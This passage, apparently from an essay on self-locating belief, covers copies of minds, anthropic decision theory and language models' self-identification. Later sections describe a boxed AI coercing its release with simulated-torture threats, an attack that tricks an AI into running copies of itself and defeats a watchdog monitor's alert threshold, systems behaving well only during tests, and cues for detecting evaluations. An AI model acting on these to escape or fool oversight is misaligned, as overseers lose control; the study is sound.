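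The copy becomes seriously mistaken only if it favours being human. If both subjects adopt a discount of 0.1, each has a credence of 0.91 in being human, which is nearly right for the volunteer but badly wrong for the copy. The copy would then count as deceived, but only because it had applied the discount. The copy remembers the plan, and if it gives that memory proper weight, it may be unsure whether there is a bed under it, but it isn't deceived. This is a serious problem for using center bias to support the human default.

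The definition of deception also affects ordinary predictions. Suppose Eve knows that she has a one in 100 million chance of spontaneously vaporising, and she expects to go on living. If that expectation means she counts as deceived in the world where she vaporises, then center bias requires her to think vaporising less likely than its known chance.

Dogramaci and colleagues haven't found a good definition, but they don't claim that one is impossible. They mention that we could avoid the circle by favouring centers for physical reasons, such as being early in the history of the universe, but they call this brute force and don't recommend it. A defender of the human default could similarly give more credence to minds in brains than to minds in computers. But this bias would apply equally to a program that knew it was a program and saw its surroundings accurately, so it can't be based on the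 entitlement to trust experience.

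## Should you believe, or act on, the likelier scenario?

A subject in the nine-copy version of the scan case who accepts center indifference has a credence of 0.9 in being an AI. She could stop there, or she could believe outright that she is an AI, as most people believe that they had breakfast. Either way, she still has to decide how to act. It isn't safe to assume that her credence determines her belief or that her belief determines her action.

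Someone who follows the likelier-scenario rule works out which scenario has the higher credence, then settles on it and treats it as true. With nine AI copies and one human, all ten subjects conclude "I am an AI", and nine of them are right.

With one copy, if both subjects give the same answer, exactly one of them is right. Answering at random doesn't improve on this. If each says "I am the human" with probability *q*, the volunteer is right with probability *q* and the copy with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected number of right answers is always 1. The rule favors neither answer here, because the two scenarios are equally likely.

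### Guesses and estimates

The rule suits a quiz that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. With nine copies, "I am an AI" has an expected score of 0.9, and "I am the human" has 0.1. If the quiz also deducts three points for a wrong answer and lets people pass, a subject should answer only if her credence is above 0.75. With nine copies she should still say "I am an AI", for an expected score of 0.6. With two copies she should pass, because "I am an AI" has an expected score of −1/3, even though she is twice as likely to be an AI as the human.

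A credence is more like an estimate than a guess on a quiz. The aim of an estimate is to be close, so 3.5 could be a sensible estimate of how many children someone has, even though it would be a silly guess. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, treat a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. They measure the credence's inaccuracy by squaring the difference between it and the truth value.

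Suppose there are *n* copies, and all the subjects have the same credence *c* in being the human. The human's squared error is (1 − *c*)² and each copy's is *c*², so:

total squared error = (1 − *c*)² + *nc*²

The slope of this curve is −2(1 − *c*) + 2*nc*, which is zero when *c* = 1/(*n* + 1). The total is therefore smallest at the credence that follows from center indifference. The table gives the totals for nine copies, both for this score and for a simpler one that doesn't square the errors.

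| Everyone's credence in being the human | Total squared error | Total unsquared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The unsquared score favours certainty, as the quiz does. Kierland and Monton reject it because it rewards people for having credences that their evidence doesn't support. A weather forecaster who thinks the probability of rain is 0.8 has an expected unsquared error of 0.32 if she reports 0.8, but only 0.2 if she reports 1. Her expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.2, respectively, so under the squared score she does best by reporting what she thinks.

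Squared error gives a subject a reason not to round 0.9 up to 1, but it doesn't prove that 0.9 was the right credence. The total weights everyone's error equally, and someone who favours the human can reject that weighting. If she counts the human's error ten times as heavily as each copy's, the best credence in being the human is 10/19, or about 0.53. Center bias with a discount of 0.1 gives the same credence.

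### Scoring by person or by world

Whether we add up the subjects' errors or average them matters when the number of copies depends on a coin toss, but not when it is fixed. Suppose again that the engineers start nine copies if a fair coin lands tails and none if it lands heads, and that they repeat this 1,000 times. About 500 runs will have one subject and about 500 will have ten, for a total of 1,000 humans and about 4,500 copies.

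If every subject concludes "I am an AI", 4,500 of the 5,500 are right, or 82 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if they all conclude "I am the human". But "I am the human" does better if we work out the proportion of right answers in each run and then average over the runs. It is right for every subject after heads and for one in ten after tails, which averages 55 per cent. The likelier-scenario rule therefore leads to opposite conclusions depending on whether we count subjects or runs.

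Kierland and Monton found the same split for credences in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Minimizing the expected total of squared errors gives a credence of 1/3 in heads, and minimizing their expected average within each world gives 1/2. They think either answer is permissible for Beauty, because both wakings are hers and she may or may not care about her accuracy on the other day. In the scan case with a coin, the two methods give 1/11 and 1/2, which match self-indication and self-sampling respectively.

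For duplicates, Kierland and Monton favour averaging errors over adding them up. They argue that a person should try to make her own beliefs accurate and shouldn't give up any of that accuracy to improve other people's beliefs. They also think adding up errors leads to absurd results. Suppose you give a tiny credence to the idea that the world splits into a billion duplicates every second. The reasoning behind 1/3 would make that credence grow every second until you were nearly certain. Frank Arntzenius told them he avoids this by giving the idea a credence of exactly zero. They reply that nothing could then persuade him of it, not even God announcing it.

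The argument about splitting worlds is strong, but it is a version of the familiar complaint about self-indication. The argument about other people's beliefs is weaker. A subject who doesn't know which person she is can't separate her own errors from everyone else's. Someone who prefers to add up errors can therefore reply that each extra copy is another person the subject might be.

Averaging also has a drawback. Once a subject learns that she is the human, both methods give a credence of 1/2 in heads, so averaging gives the same pair of answers as compartmentalized conditionalization and conflicts with Bayes' rule in the same way. Kierland and Monton accept that the rule sometimes fails for self-locating beliefs. Builes offers some support for this in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, arguing that people who think rationality concerns only a person at a single time should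 hold that purely self-locating information is never evidence about anything else.

### A warning from lotteries

Suppose the engineers make 999 copies, so that each subject has a credence of 0.999 in being an AI. Henry Kyburg's 1961 lottery paradox is a reason to be cautious about moving from such a high credence to outright belief. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that is enough for belief, you may believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Putting these beliefs together, you should believe that every ticket will lose, but you know that one will win.

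The same thing happens to a subject who knows that the engineers have numbered the thousand candidates. She may believe that she isn't number 1, that she isn't number 2, and so on, until she has ruled out everyone she could be. "I am an AI" is one of these beliefs, because it amounts to believing that she doesn't have the human's number.

Kyburg's solution was to keep the separate beliefs and deny that people must believe everything that follows from them together. One could instead require a credence of 1 for belief, but then hardly anyone could believe anything. Some philosophers conclude that a high probability based only on numbers never justifies outright belief. On that view, the subject can be 99.9 per cent confident that she is an AI without being entitled to believe it. If she looked at her thumb and found no cut, she could believe it, because she would have evidence about herself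 and not just about the number of candidates.

The likelier-scenario rule has a related weakness, since the likeliest scenario can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose a subject with nine copies has a mild bias and gives each copy half as much credence as the human. Her credence is then about 0.18 for being the human and 0.09 for being each copy. "AI" is likelier than "human" by 0.82 to 0.18, but the human is the likeliest of the ten individual candidates.

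Treating a likely scenario as true can also lead to mistakes, because someone who is certain has no reason to pay attention to later evidence. Suppose a subject with nine copies passes the dizziness test and then an equally informative, independent test. Her credence in being the human should rise from 0.1 to about 0.73. If she had settled on "I am an AI" and stopped tracking her credence, she would dismiss both results as flukes.

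### When the less likely scenario should decide

Suppose the volunteer has a heart condition and must take a tablet at eight o'clock. The simulated room has a matching tablet, which only leaves a bitter taste in a copy's mouth. Taking the tablet is worth 100 to the human, and skipping it is worth 1 to a copy. With nine copies, the expected value of taking it is 0.1 × 100, or 10, and that of skipping it is 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. Each subject should therefore take the tablet, even though she is probably an AI.

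A subject who followed the likelier-scenario rule would skip the tablet, reasoning that she is an AI and that AIs don't need tablets. The human volunteer would reason the same way and miss her medicine. The mistake is to ignore the 0.1 chance of being human without considering what depends on it. People avoid this mistake whenever they fasten a seat belt without believing that they will crash.

The number of copies still matters. With 999 copies, taking the tablet has an expected value of 0.1 and skipping it has an expected value of 0.999, so a subject should skip it. The two values are equal when there are exactly 100 copies. Acting as the human by default is therefore quite different from believing by default that one is the human. With nine copies, a subject could sensibly act as the human would without believing that she is the human, but with 999 copies she would need some other reason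 to act that way.

She can also do the sum without asking which one she is. All ten subjects reason the same way and will do the same thing, so she can compare policies for the whole group. If everyone takes the tablet, the human gains 100. If everyone skips it, the nine copies gain 9 in total. These figures are ten times the expected values of 10 and 0.9, so the comparison comes out the same. The two methods always agree when the number of subjects is fixed, everyone's interests count equally, and each subject's choice affects only herself.

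The two methods can disagree if the choices affect other people. Suppose each subject can press a button that takes 1 from her and gives 1 to each of the other nine. If everyone presses, each ends up with a net gain of 8. But each subject can reason that her choice won't affect what the others do, so she will be better off by 1 if she doesn't press. If they all reason this way, nobody gains anything. Causal decision theory recommends not pressing, because it counts only what a person's own choice brings about. Evidential decision theory recommends pressing, because it treats her choice as evidence about what the others will do.

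### Decisions without a credence

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to work out what people in these cases should do without first settling their self-locating credences. In one of his examples, which is close to the scan case, researchers flip a fair coin and create one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Whoever wakes can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and the question is how much they should be willing to pay for it.

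Armstrong imagines someone who makes the decision beforehand on behalf of everyone who will wake. She knows that identical people will make the same choice. If she cares about the total amount they gain and the price is £*x*, then tails brings a gain of 2(1 − *x*) and heads brings a loss of *x*. Each has a probability of one half:

expected total gain = ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

The expected total gain is positive when *x* is less than 2/3, so they should pay up to about 67p. If she cares about the average gain instead, tails counts as 1 − *x*, and the expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, or ½ − *x*, so they should pay up to 50p. Both calculations use only the coin's known probability. With nine copies after tails, as in the scan case with a coin, the limits would be about 91p for the total gain and 50p for the average.

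The answer for selfish people depends on what they count as themselves. Call the two possible people Ann and Beth, and suppose each is equally likely to be the one who exists after heads. If Ann cares only about her own body, she doesn't care what Beth wins or loses in a world that contains only Beth. If she identifies with anyone who has her mind, she counts Beth's loss after heads as her own, but she still doesn't care about Beth when both exist.

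| What the buyer cares about | Highest price for the coupon |
|---|---|
| A cause that all the money will serve | 67p |
| The total welfare of everyone who wakes | 67p |
| The average welfare of everyone who wakes | 50p |
| Herself, defined by her body | 67p |
| Herself, defined by her mind | 50p |

Armstrong derives these prices from three principles. First, people can commit in advance to a later decision, as long as they will remember the commitment and still want the same things. Second, how a problem arose makes no difference, so people the researchers create from nothing should choose as they would if an earlier self had planned for them. Third, people should choose alike in two problems that offer them the same possible joint choices, with the same value to each person. He needs the third principle only for selfish people, and admits that a causal decision theorist could reject it.

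Armstrong introduces self-confirming linkings to cover people who aren't exactly alike. A linking restricts the combinations of choices that two people might make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. For identical people, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" isn't, because even if both believed it, they would still reason in the same way and choose alike. Someone who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone else who would do the same, then picks the best option given that linking and the ordinary probabilities.

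Linking choices can help when a copy differs slightly from the volunteer. Armstrong imagines that each buyer has a 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon at an extra 5p because they like its colour. The buyers can still link their choices at prices below 67p or above 72p, but not at prices in between. People with different interests pose a harder problem, because they may prefer different linkings and have to bargain over them. Armstrong leaves this problem open and doesn't claim that his theory is ideal.

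Armstrong has another reason for avoiding self-locating credences. In a later post, he says he has shown that no theory of probability for a duplicated Sleeping Beauty can satisfy two conditions that seem obvious. The first, a form of Reflection, is that her credence now should match what she expects it to be later. The second is that she should use Bayes' rule as usual when duplication isn't at issue. Self-indication and self-sampling had similar problems in the scan case with a coin.

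Anthropic decision theory works well for the coupon because everyone who wakes in a given world gets the same result. The tablet, however, is worth 100 to one subject and slightly less than zero to the others. Someone who cares about all ten can compare the group's totals, but a subject who cares only about herself wants to know how likely she is to be the one with heart trouble. She needs some way to weigh the ten people she might be, and it is hard to see how those weights would differ from credences.

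### Why bets do not reveal the credence

People often measure a credence by asking what odds someone would accept. This works badly here because the best bet depends on whose winnings and losses matter. Suppose there is one human and one copy, and each can pay £8 for a ticket that pays £10 if she is the human. At a credence of one half she should refuse, since the ticket's expected payout is only £5. But if the copy's money is simulated and can't be spent, both should buy, because the human would gain £2 and the copy would lose nothing that matters. They would bet as if they were at least 80 per cent confident of being the human, even though their credence was still one half.

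The same problem affects the coupon. Someone who uses self-indication has a credence of 2/3 in tails, so she will pay up to 67p if she considers only her own purchase. Someone who uses self-sampling has a credence of 1/2, but she will also pay up to 67p if she cares about the other person's winnings and realises that the other person will do as she does, because she then counts the tails result twice. Armstrong concludes that we can't work out either a person's credence or her decision theory from her choices alone.

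Some philosophers have tried to settle the matter with a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a coin decides whether there is no copy (heads) or one (tails), and everyone who wakes keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads. The evening before, a bookmaker offers the volunteer a bet that pays her £15 on tails and costs her £15 on heads. In the morning, he offers everyone who wakes a bet that pays £10 on heads and costs £10 on tails. If they all accept, the bookmaker makes £5 whatever happens. On heads, the volunteer loses £15 and wins back £10, while on tails she wins £15 but she and her copy then lose £10 each.

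The loss is guaranteed only if we add the two subjects' losses together. If they have separate bank accounts, the volunteer loses £5 on heads and wins £5 on tails, which is a fair bet. The copy loses £10, but it exists only on tails and did not take part in the evening's bet. Armstrong makes this objection to Dutch book arguments for self-indication, because they depend on an unexamined assumption about how much the subjects care about one another.

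A subject who did share an account with the copy could refuse the morning bet by reasoning evidentially, since her acceptance would mean that the copy had accepted too. But this doesn't protect her from every such scheme, and *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) describes one aimed at people who reason this way. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) takes another approach and looks for credences that would lead a causal decision theorist to choose whatever policy was best in advance. Its definition of a theory of self-locating belief rules out credences that vary with what the person wants, but if Armstrong is right, the best policy does vary in that way.

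Armstrong uses this to reinterpret the Presumptuous Philosopher, who is almost certain that the universe is the one with vastly more observers. Armstrong thinks a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, because he gains only one prize however many copies of him win. If the philosopher cares about everyone's total winnings, he should accept enormous odds, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion copies of him will win the same bet. Neither bet requires him to tell the physicists that their experiment is pointless.

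Average utilitarians' bets can make them seem more pessimistic about humanity's survival than they are. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, and will number 1,000 people if it does and 10 if it doesn't. An average utilitarian can choose a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives or one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. She should prefer the coin coupon, even if she thinks survival and heads are equally likely. A pound adds a hundred times as much to average welfare among 10 people as among 1,000, and only the coin coupon can pay if there are just 10.

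Rewards and penalties can also give people a reason to want the wrong credence. Kierland and Monton imagine that Beauty and any duplicate will feel pain in proportion to how inaccurate their credences about the coin are. They think 1/2 is the right credence for her, but a utilitarian planning ahead would want her to have 1/3, because that would minimise the total pain.

### The AI in a box

Armstrong also devised a case in which counting copies leads to a disastrous decision. In a forum post called *The AI in a box boxes you*, a powerful AI on an isolated computer can only exchange text with a man named Dave. It threatens to create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. It says the copies will relive his last five minutes exactly, and that it will torture only those who refuse. Then it asks how sure he is that he is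 outside the box.

Suppose exactly a million copies are already running. By center indifference, Dave's credence that he is the real Dave is one in 1,000,001. If he is a copy, nothing he does can release the AI, and he will be tortured if he refuses. If he applies the likelier-scenario rule, he will conclude that he is a copy and that the release button is harmless to the world, so he will press it. The real Dave will reason the same way and release the AI.

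Stakes matter here as they did with the tablet. The chance that Dave is outside is tiny, but only then does his choice affect everyone else. If he cares about all concerned, he should compare what happens if all the Daves agree, in which case the AI certainly gets out, with what happens if they all refuse, in which case it stays in the box and a million copies may suffer. Unlike in the tablet case, this comparison doesn't clearly favour acting as if he were the human outside, since a billion years of torture is appalling. A Dave who cares only about himself, like Dr. Evil, has an even stronger reason to give in. The threat is therefore serious if it is genuine.

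He has good reasons to doubt that it is. An AI that has only exchanged text with him is unlikely to know enough to copy his brain, and it has an obvious motive to lie. If Dave could reach the power switch in ten seconds, the AI would also have to simulate about three million billion seconds of experience every second to finish the torture in time. And once he had refused, the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

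How much these doubts help depends on whether he uses self-sampling or self-indication. Suppose he thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the million copies exist. With self-sampling, he should put the chance that he is a copy at about one in a thousand too. With self-indication, he compares the expected number of copies, 1,000, with the one original, so he should still be 99.9 per cent confident that he is a copy. On this method, he should think he is probably outside only if he gives the AI's claim less than a one in a million chance of being true.

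The doubt about brain scans is also weaker than it looks, because the AI could invent a person with a false past and put him in front of a simulated terminal. That person might reason, as Dave does, that no AI could have scanned him. If Dave were invented, he couldn't rely on what he thinks he knows about computers either, so it is hard for him to say how likely any of this is.

The other main reply is to always refuse such threats. An AI that can copy Dave accurately can predict what he will do, so it has no reason to threaten him if he always refuses. Suppose it would always threaten someone who gives in, but would threaten a refuser only one time in a thousand, by mistake. Someone who gives in then lets the AI out every time, while a refuser risks the torture one time in a thousand. Refusing is the better policy unless the torture is more than a thousand times as bad as releasing the AI.

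This is a good argument for adopting the policy before the conversation starts. It is less comforting to someone who has just received the threat, because most of the policy's benefit was in preventing the threat. The argument also assumes that the AI's behaviour depends on Dave's policy. An AI could commit to threatening everyone, whether or not they give in, and an AI that enjoyed torture wouldn't need him to give in. Dave could try to reverse the odds by arranging for a friendly AI to run far more copies of this conversation later and reward those who refuse. The boxed AI could then promise even more copies, and Dave and the AI would be in the same kind of race as Dr. Evil and the Philosophy Defense Force.

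## Can an AI system face this question today?

Nobody can copy a person into a computer, but a program's developers can save its exact state, start it a thousand times from that state and give every run the same input. The runs will go through the same steps until their inputs differ or they draw different random numbers. The engineers in the scan case need an extraordinary scanner and a convincing simulated ceiling, whereas the developers of a program that receives only text or numbers can simply send it the same input again.

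Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, argue that some AI agents would be justified in having self-locating uncertainty. They use "agent" for any program that makes decisions, from a short script to a language model. An agent learns about its surroundings only through a stream of bits, and a tester can supply the same bits that a real environment would. An agent could therefore know all about these tests and still be unable to tell whether it was in one. If it found out that it was, it would learn only which run it was, whereas a person who discovered that she lived in a simulation would have to change her whole picture of the world.

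One objection is that simulated consciousness isn't real, so a conscious agent could always tell that it wasn't simulated. Kovarik and colleagues reply that this would at most rule out indistinguishable simulations of conscious agents. Developers already test many simpler programs that can't distinguish a test from real use. Most of these programs don't represent the uncertainty, but a programmer could write it in. If a trading program runs on recorded prices 99 times for every time it really trades, its code could assign a probability of 0.99 to the current run being a test. The program could sensibly base its choices on that figure even if it had no experiences.

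The trading program may be unsure whether its trades are real, but it is software either way. In the scan case, whether events are real is only part of the question.

### Games between programs that simulate each other

Kovarik and colleagues use this uncertainty to get agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

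A device that simulates the agents' meeting once and shows them the result doesn't get them to cooperate. Agents who have watched a simulation know that they are real, so they defect, and the simulated agents gain nothing by cooperating. The outcome changes if the simulated agents also have the device, because they may then watch a simulation of their own, whose agents may watch another. To keep the chain of simulations from going on forever, the device has a small chance, such as 1 per cent, of not running a simulation each time it is used. The agents in the deepest simulation choose first, and the agents at each level above see all the choices made below them before making their own. Only the real agents' choices bring payoffs, and the agents at every level care only about those payoffs.

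An agent that has watched seven simulations could be real, or could be in a simulation that others are watching. If the device agrees to simulate with probability *p*, the probability that exactly *n* levels lie above the agent is *pⁿ*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.99, the agent has only a 0.01 chance of being real. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent that defects gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above see the defection and defect too, so the real payoff is 1:

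expected payoff from defecting = 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04

Cooperating brings 3, so neither agent has a reason to defect. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever *p* is greater than one half.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with probability *p* of another round after each. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. In the repeated game, play reaches round *k* + 1 with probability *pᵏ*, so that round has weight *pᵏ*(1 − *p*) when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. In the simulation game, *pᵏ*(1 − *p*) is also the probability that the real agents watch exactly *k* simulations before they choose. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

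One drawback is that repeated games have many equilibria, some of them unfair. For example, one agent might defect whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten and demand that the other still cooperate. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use the device only if everyone gains, since each player would have to agree to act through an agent that the device can simulate.

The agents can work out the 0.01 without center indifference. Each chain of simulations has only one level whose agents have watched exactly seven, so an agent at that level is uncertain about the length of the chain, not its place in it. Adlam would call this superficially self-locating uncertainty. Self-indication gives 0.01, and so does self-sampling if the reference class includes only agents with the same evidence. Self-sampling with a wider class gives more weight to shorter chains, which makes the agent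 more confident that it is real.

The method is easiest to apply when the agents have little contact with the world. Kovarik and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did. Each authorises Cecile to donate up to $100,000 and sends her a program that reads the amounts chosen in lower-level simulations and returns an amount. Cecile can easily make the simulated runs match the real one, because the programs receive only a list of numbers. If the programs had to pay through their owners' online bank accounts, she would also have to replicate the banks' systems.

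### Real Alice and Dream Alice

A few years earlier, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had suggested that powerful AI systems should perhaps have this kind of uncertainty built in. Copies of a system may run in a test, in real use or on a computer that a hacker controls. The paper compares such a system to Alice, who wakes up and is briefly unsure whether she is "Real Alice" or "Dream Alice". It calls this "self-indication uncertainty", a broad term for being unsure which copy one is.

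The uncertainty might make a system safer. A system that thought it might still be in a test would have a reason to obey a shutdown order. If it disobeyed, its developers might never deploy it, and it would have no chance to pursue its aims in the real world. A system that thought it might be on a hacker's computer might take extra precautions before disabling part of a power grid. An uncertain system could also choose a single policy for all its copies.

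*ARCHES* also warned that a system that wonders whether it is in a test might find out, and could then behave well only during tests. The argument about shutdown has the same weakness, because it gives the system no reason to obey once it knows it has been deployed.

### A message that asks for copies

An attacker could also exploit a system's uncertainty about which copy it is. Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions* describes an AI system, A, that manages a user's computer by predicting what the user would do and doing the same. A human makes 1 per cent of the decisions. A receives a message with an instruction to run a program, P, which would start *N* copies of A from its exact current state. Inside P, another program makes the human's decisions and always responds to this message by running P. There is a small chance that an earlier attack has already started P on this computer.

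The human would discard the message, so A should do the same if A is the original. But if A is one of the copies, the "human" it is imitating is the attacker's program, which would run P. A therefore needs to estimate how likely it is to be a copy.

Let ε be the probability of an earlier attack and *p* the probability that A runs P now. The probability that P runs at all is then:

*q* = ε + *p* − ε*p*

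The post gives three conclusions that A might draw:

- The expected number of copies is *qN*, and there is one original, so the probability of being a copy is *qN*/(*qN* + 1).
- If P runs, the probability of being a copy is *N*/(*N* + 1). P runs with probability *q*, so the overall probability is *qN*/(*N* + 1).
- Simulations don't matter.

The first conclusion uses self-indication and the second self-sampling. In both cases, A runs P with a probability equal to its credence that it is a copy, so *p* and *q* depend on each other.

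Suppose that ε is 0.001 and *N* is a million. If A were certain to discard the message, *q* would be 0.001, and the two methods would disagree as they did for Dave and the boxed AI, with credences in being a copy of 0.999 and 0.001. That seems to make the second method safe. But if A then runs P with probability 0.001, *q* rises to about 0.002, A's credence rises with it, and the process continues. Substituting the formula for *q* into *p* = *qN*/(*N* + 1) and solving for *p* gives the only stable value:

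*p* = ε*N*/(1 + ε*N*) = 1,000/1,001

So A ends up running P with a probability of about 0.999 by the second method and 0.999999 by the first. By the second method, *p* is only one half when *N* equals 1/ε, so *N* has to be much greater than that for *p* to be close to 1. According to the post, however, *N* only has to be greater than 1/ε by either method. With enough copies, the attack succeeds even if P wasn't running when the message arrived, because A's own willingness to run P makes the copies likely.

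The post considers several defences. Developers could run many copies of A during training and delete any that were not on the "real" computer, so that A learned to expect to be on it. But an attacker could simulate the whole training process. Developers could also use a watchdog system that alerted a human whenever it gave more than a one-in-a-million chance that the user would judge an action a critical failure. The watchdog would need only a tiny credence in being outside the simulation to raise an alert. But if it reasoned by the first method, a million copies would reduce that credence to about one in a million, and an attacker could push it below the alert threshold by running ten million.

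The most promising defence, according to the post, is to understand how the system reasons and build one that knows it may have copies but still does what the human outside would do. This follows the third conclusion and doesn't require A to believe it is the original. According to the post, it would be surprising if the problem proved central to controlling AI.

### What language models say they are

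Language models can say what they are when asked, but it is hard to know why they give a particular answer. A model may say "I am an AI" only because its developers trained it on examples in which an assistant said so, and not because it inferred this from evidence, such as having no memory of breakfast.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traces this effect in OLMo 2 1B, a small language model. The model first learned to predict text from about four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). After this pretraining, it gave "access" a probability of 0.96 as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have", and gave "feelings" only 0.0013. In 74 per cent of the cases where it claimed in the first person to be an AI, it was writing lines for a chatbot in a story. Its developers then trained it to imitate example conversations containing 0.65 billion tokens. This single stage shifted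 its completions of the sentence by a factor of about 200 and made it speak as an AI in its own replies.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found something similar in larger models in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded a model's internal activity while it answered as the usual AI assistant and while it played hundreds of characters, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to a model's activity makes it more like the assistant. They did this to two models that had only been pretrained, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models more often described helpful humans, such as therapists and consultants. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant character comes mainly from human characters in the pretraining text and becomes associated with being an AI later.

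A model that has learned from training that it is an AI could still know that it is one, just as people know their birthdays because someone told them. If so, its answer should stay the same when only the role it is playing changes. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested this with 16 models, holding 50 conversations with each model under each of six sets of instructions. Every conversation included four questions about the model's expertise, such as how it had acquired its knowledge, but none asked directly whether it was an AI. Another model judged whether each of the 19,200 answers revealed that the model being tested was an AI.

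| Instructions to the model | Answers that revealed it was an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

When the instructions don't say what they are, these models almost always indicate that they are AIs. In the professional roles, some described medical school and surgical training they had never had. The instructions had given them a human career, so they may have been playing the part rather than taking themselves to be human. In a second experiment with the neurosurgeon role, Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly", and the proportion of answers that revealed an AI rose from 22.7 to 66.6 per cent. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2 per cent.

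Lu and colleagues could change what a model said it was without changing its instructions. They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B roles such as lawyer or debugger and asked questions like "Who are you?" The models usually played the role while still describing themselves as AIs. The researchers then steered the models' internal activity away from the assistant persona. This gave the models no new evidence about what they were, but they more often stopped describing themselves as AIs. Qwen, playing an economist, said before the change that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it and afterward that it was born in São Paulo. Llama claimed human and nonhuman identities about equally often, and Gemma mostly invented nonhuman ones.

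Conversation can produce a milder version of this effect. Lu and colleagues found that discussing AI self-awareness moved all three models away from the assistant persona, while helping with coding did not. Asking a model at length what it is may therefore make its answer less reliable.

Models can also be wrong about which AI they are. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers could persuade some models that they were a different model, most easily Claude, and Google's gemini-2.0-flash gave confused answers about its identity.

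The evidence that models claim to be human when they have no role to play is mostly informal. *Why Do LLMs Think They Are Human?* reports a check by hand in which Gemini 3 Pro counted itself among humans on 189 of 200 prompts. This may show only that the model had learned to write "we" from human authors. The forum post *Should AIs have a right to their ancestral humanity?* reports that one model claimed to be 99.97 per cent certain that it was human, and lowered this only to 99.9 per cent when asked to reconsider. OpenAI's o3 claimed to be a "flesh-and-blood, coffee-powered, keyboard-tapping human". These are anecdotes, and the post doesn't show that the 99.97 per cent figure came from weighing any evidence.

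A better test makes the model use the fact that it is an AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a question from a 2024 test by Laine and colleagues in which the model must reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. A model that replies in German has done more than repeat a stock sentence. But it may still be relying on what it learned about itself in training, so the question doesn't show that it could have worked out that it is an AI.

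No one appears to have run a controlled test of whether a language model can infer if it is a human or an AI. Such a test would need a model trained without any statement of what it is, though its training data could describe both humans and AIs. Researchers would then vary the evidence in its input and see whether its credence that it is an AI changed by the right amount.

### What a model can check

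A model in such a test could use its instructions as evidence by comparing how likely a human and an AI would be to receive them. People often give language models instructions like "you are a renowned neurosurgeon", but hardly anyone needs to tell a human neurosurgeon what she is. The likelihood ratio for these instructions therefore favours being an AI, even though they describe a human. The same is true of instructions that say "you are not human".

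The tools and the form of the input also provide clues. A model that can search the web only by writing a command in a fixed format has evidence that it is a program. Similar clues can help it tell whether it is being tested, which is the ability that *ARCHES* warned about. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Needham and colleagues that identified several signs of a test, including specialised vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversation.

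A model's own writing is a poorer guide to whether it is the human or the AI. Simple statistics can distinguish human text from AI text, but *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that models do this badly when asked directly. Some lean towards answering "human" and others towards "AI", so if a model reread its own answers to judge who wrote them, its judgement might depend more on its bias than on the text.

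A model can't reliably determine some other facts from its input. It can't be sure that its user is a person. In the long conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, another language model played the user, and a human checked that the result seemed natural. A model also can't tell a tester's well-forged search result from a real one, or know how many other runs have received the same input. In Diep's experiment, all 50 conversations with a given model under the same instructions began with the same question. At that point, the model could not have determined from the input which of the 50 conversations it was in, but it could still have concluded that it was an AI, because an AI was answering in all of them.
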